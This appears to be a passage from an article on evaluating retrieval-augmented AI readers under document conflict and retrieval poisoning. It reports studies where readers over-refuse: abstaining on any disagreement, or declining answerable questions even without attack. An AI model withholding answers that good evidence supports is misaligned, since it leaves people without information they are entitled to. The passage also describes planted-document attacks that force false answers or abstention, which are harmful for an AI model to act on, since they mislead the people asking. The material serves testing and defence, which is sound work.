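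| New kind of conflict, threshold chosen again | 30% (24–37%) | 10% (5–20%) |

The risk tripled while coverage hardly changed, so a developer watching only the abstention rate would have noticed nothing. The last row helps find the cause. A stricter threshold brings the risk back to 10%, so the ranking still works for the most confident answers. If no threshold had done so at a useful coverage, the designers would have needed a better confidence score or a more accurate reader. The last row uses the test's own answers to choose the threshold, so its risk is probably too optimistic and shouldn't count as the reader's score.

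When a test includes several versions of each question, confidence intervals should be calculated by resampling whole questions, because responses to the same question are related. For example, 200 questions with the documents in two orders give 400 responses, but these form 200 related pairs. An interval for one kind of conflict also doesn't cover other kinds. Repeating the test with each kind held out in turn, and reporting the worst result as well as the average, gives a better idea of how a system might score on a new kind.

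### Planted documents and forced abstention

An attacker can plant a document to make a reader give a false answer or to stop it from answering. Defences against false answers can make it easier to block correct ones. If a reader abstains whenever documents disagree, one planted document can block an answer that nine reliable documents support. Ordinary mistakes can also block answers. If each of ten documents has an independent 2% chance of containing a conflicting error, at least one will contain such an error for 18% of questions.

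Suppose three readers correctly answer the same 100 questions, and a tester then adds a planted document to the set of documents for each question. The other documents in each set still contain enough evidence to answer its question.

| Reader | Repeats the false answer | Abstains | Still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the most relevant document | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Abstains on any disagreement | 0 | 100 | 0 |
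| Weighs the sources | 8 | 12 | 80 |

If a test counted only false answers, the second reader would rank first, so the results also have to include abstentions, as well as accuracy when no document is planted.

In the November 2026 thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, planted text made an undefended system give a false value for 33 of 150 questions about UK building rules. Most of the defences tested reduced such errors to below the thesis's chosen limit. But every version that checked answers against their cited evidence met the limit by declining 69% to 80% of the questions under attack, and accuracy without an attack fell by up to 74 points. In the main experiment, the check never identified a contradiction and only reported that it couldn't confirm the answer.

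A filter that admitted only registered documents did better, with no measurable loss of accuracy in the version used. But it removed unregistered documents without judging their content, so its success isn't evidence that the system could recognise a false document.

*Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) measured forced abstention directly. On HotpotQA questions, an attack made eight models, all now well out of date, decline to answer between 64.7% and 97.1% of the time, with GPT-4 at 79.3%. The researchers had first removed 3,173 of the 7,405 questions because the system refused them even without an attack. If they had kept those questions and the system had still refused them, GPT-4's figure would have been about 88%, but nearly half of its refusals would have happened without the attack. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) found that forced abstention persisted even when documents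 with the right answer were still in the prompt, so retrieving good evidence is not a sufficient defence.

An abstention can be the correct response to the documents even when an attacker forced it by planting one of them. If an attacker had planted the history book in the treaty example, some tests would still count an abstention as right, even though the attacker had kept the date from the person who asked. Testers should record this loss separately from the reader's errors. If the rules allow a two-sided answer, the person at least sees the true date and can check the archive.
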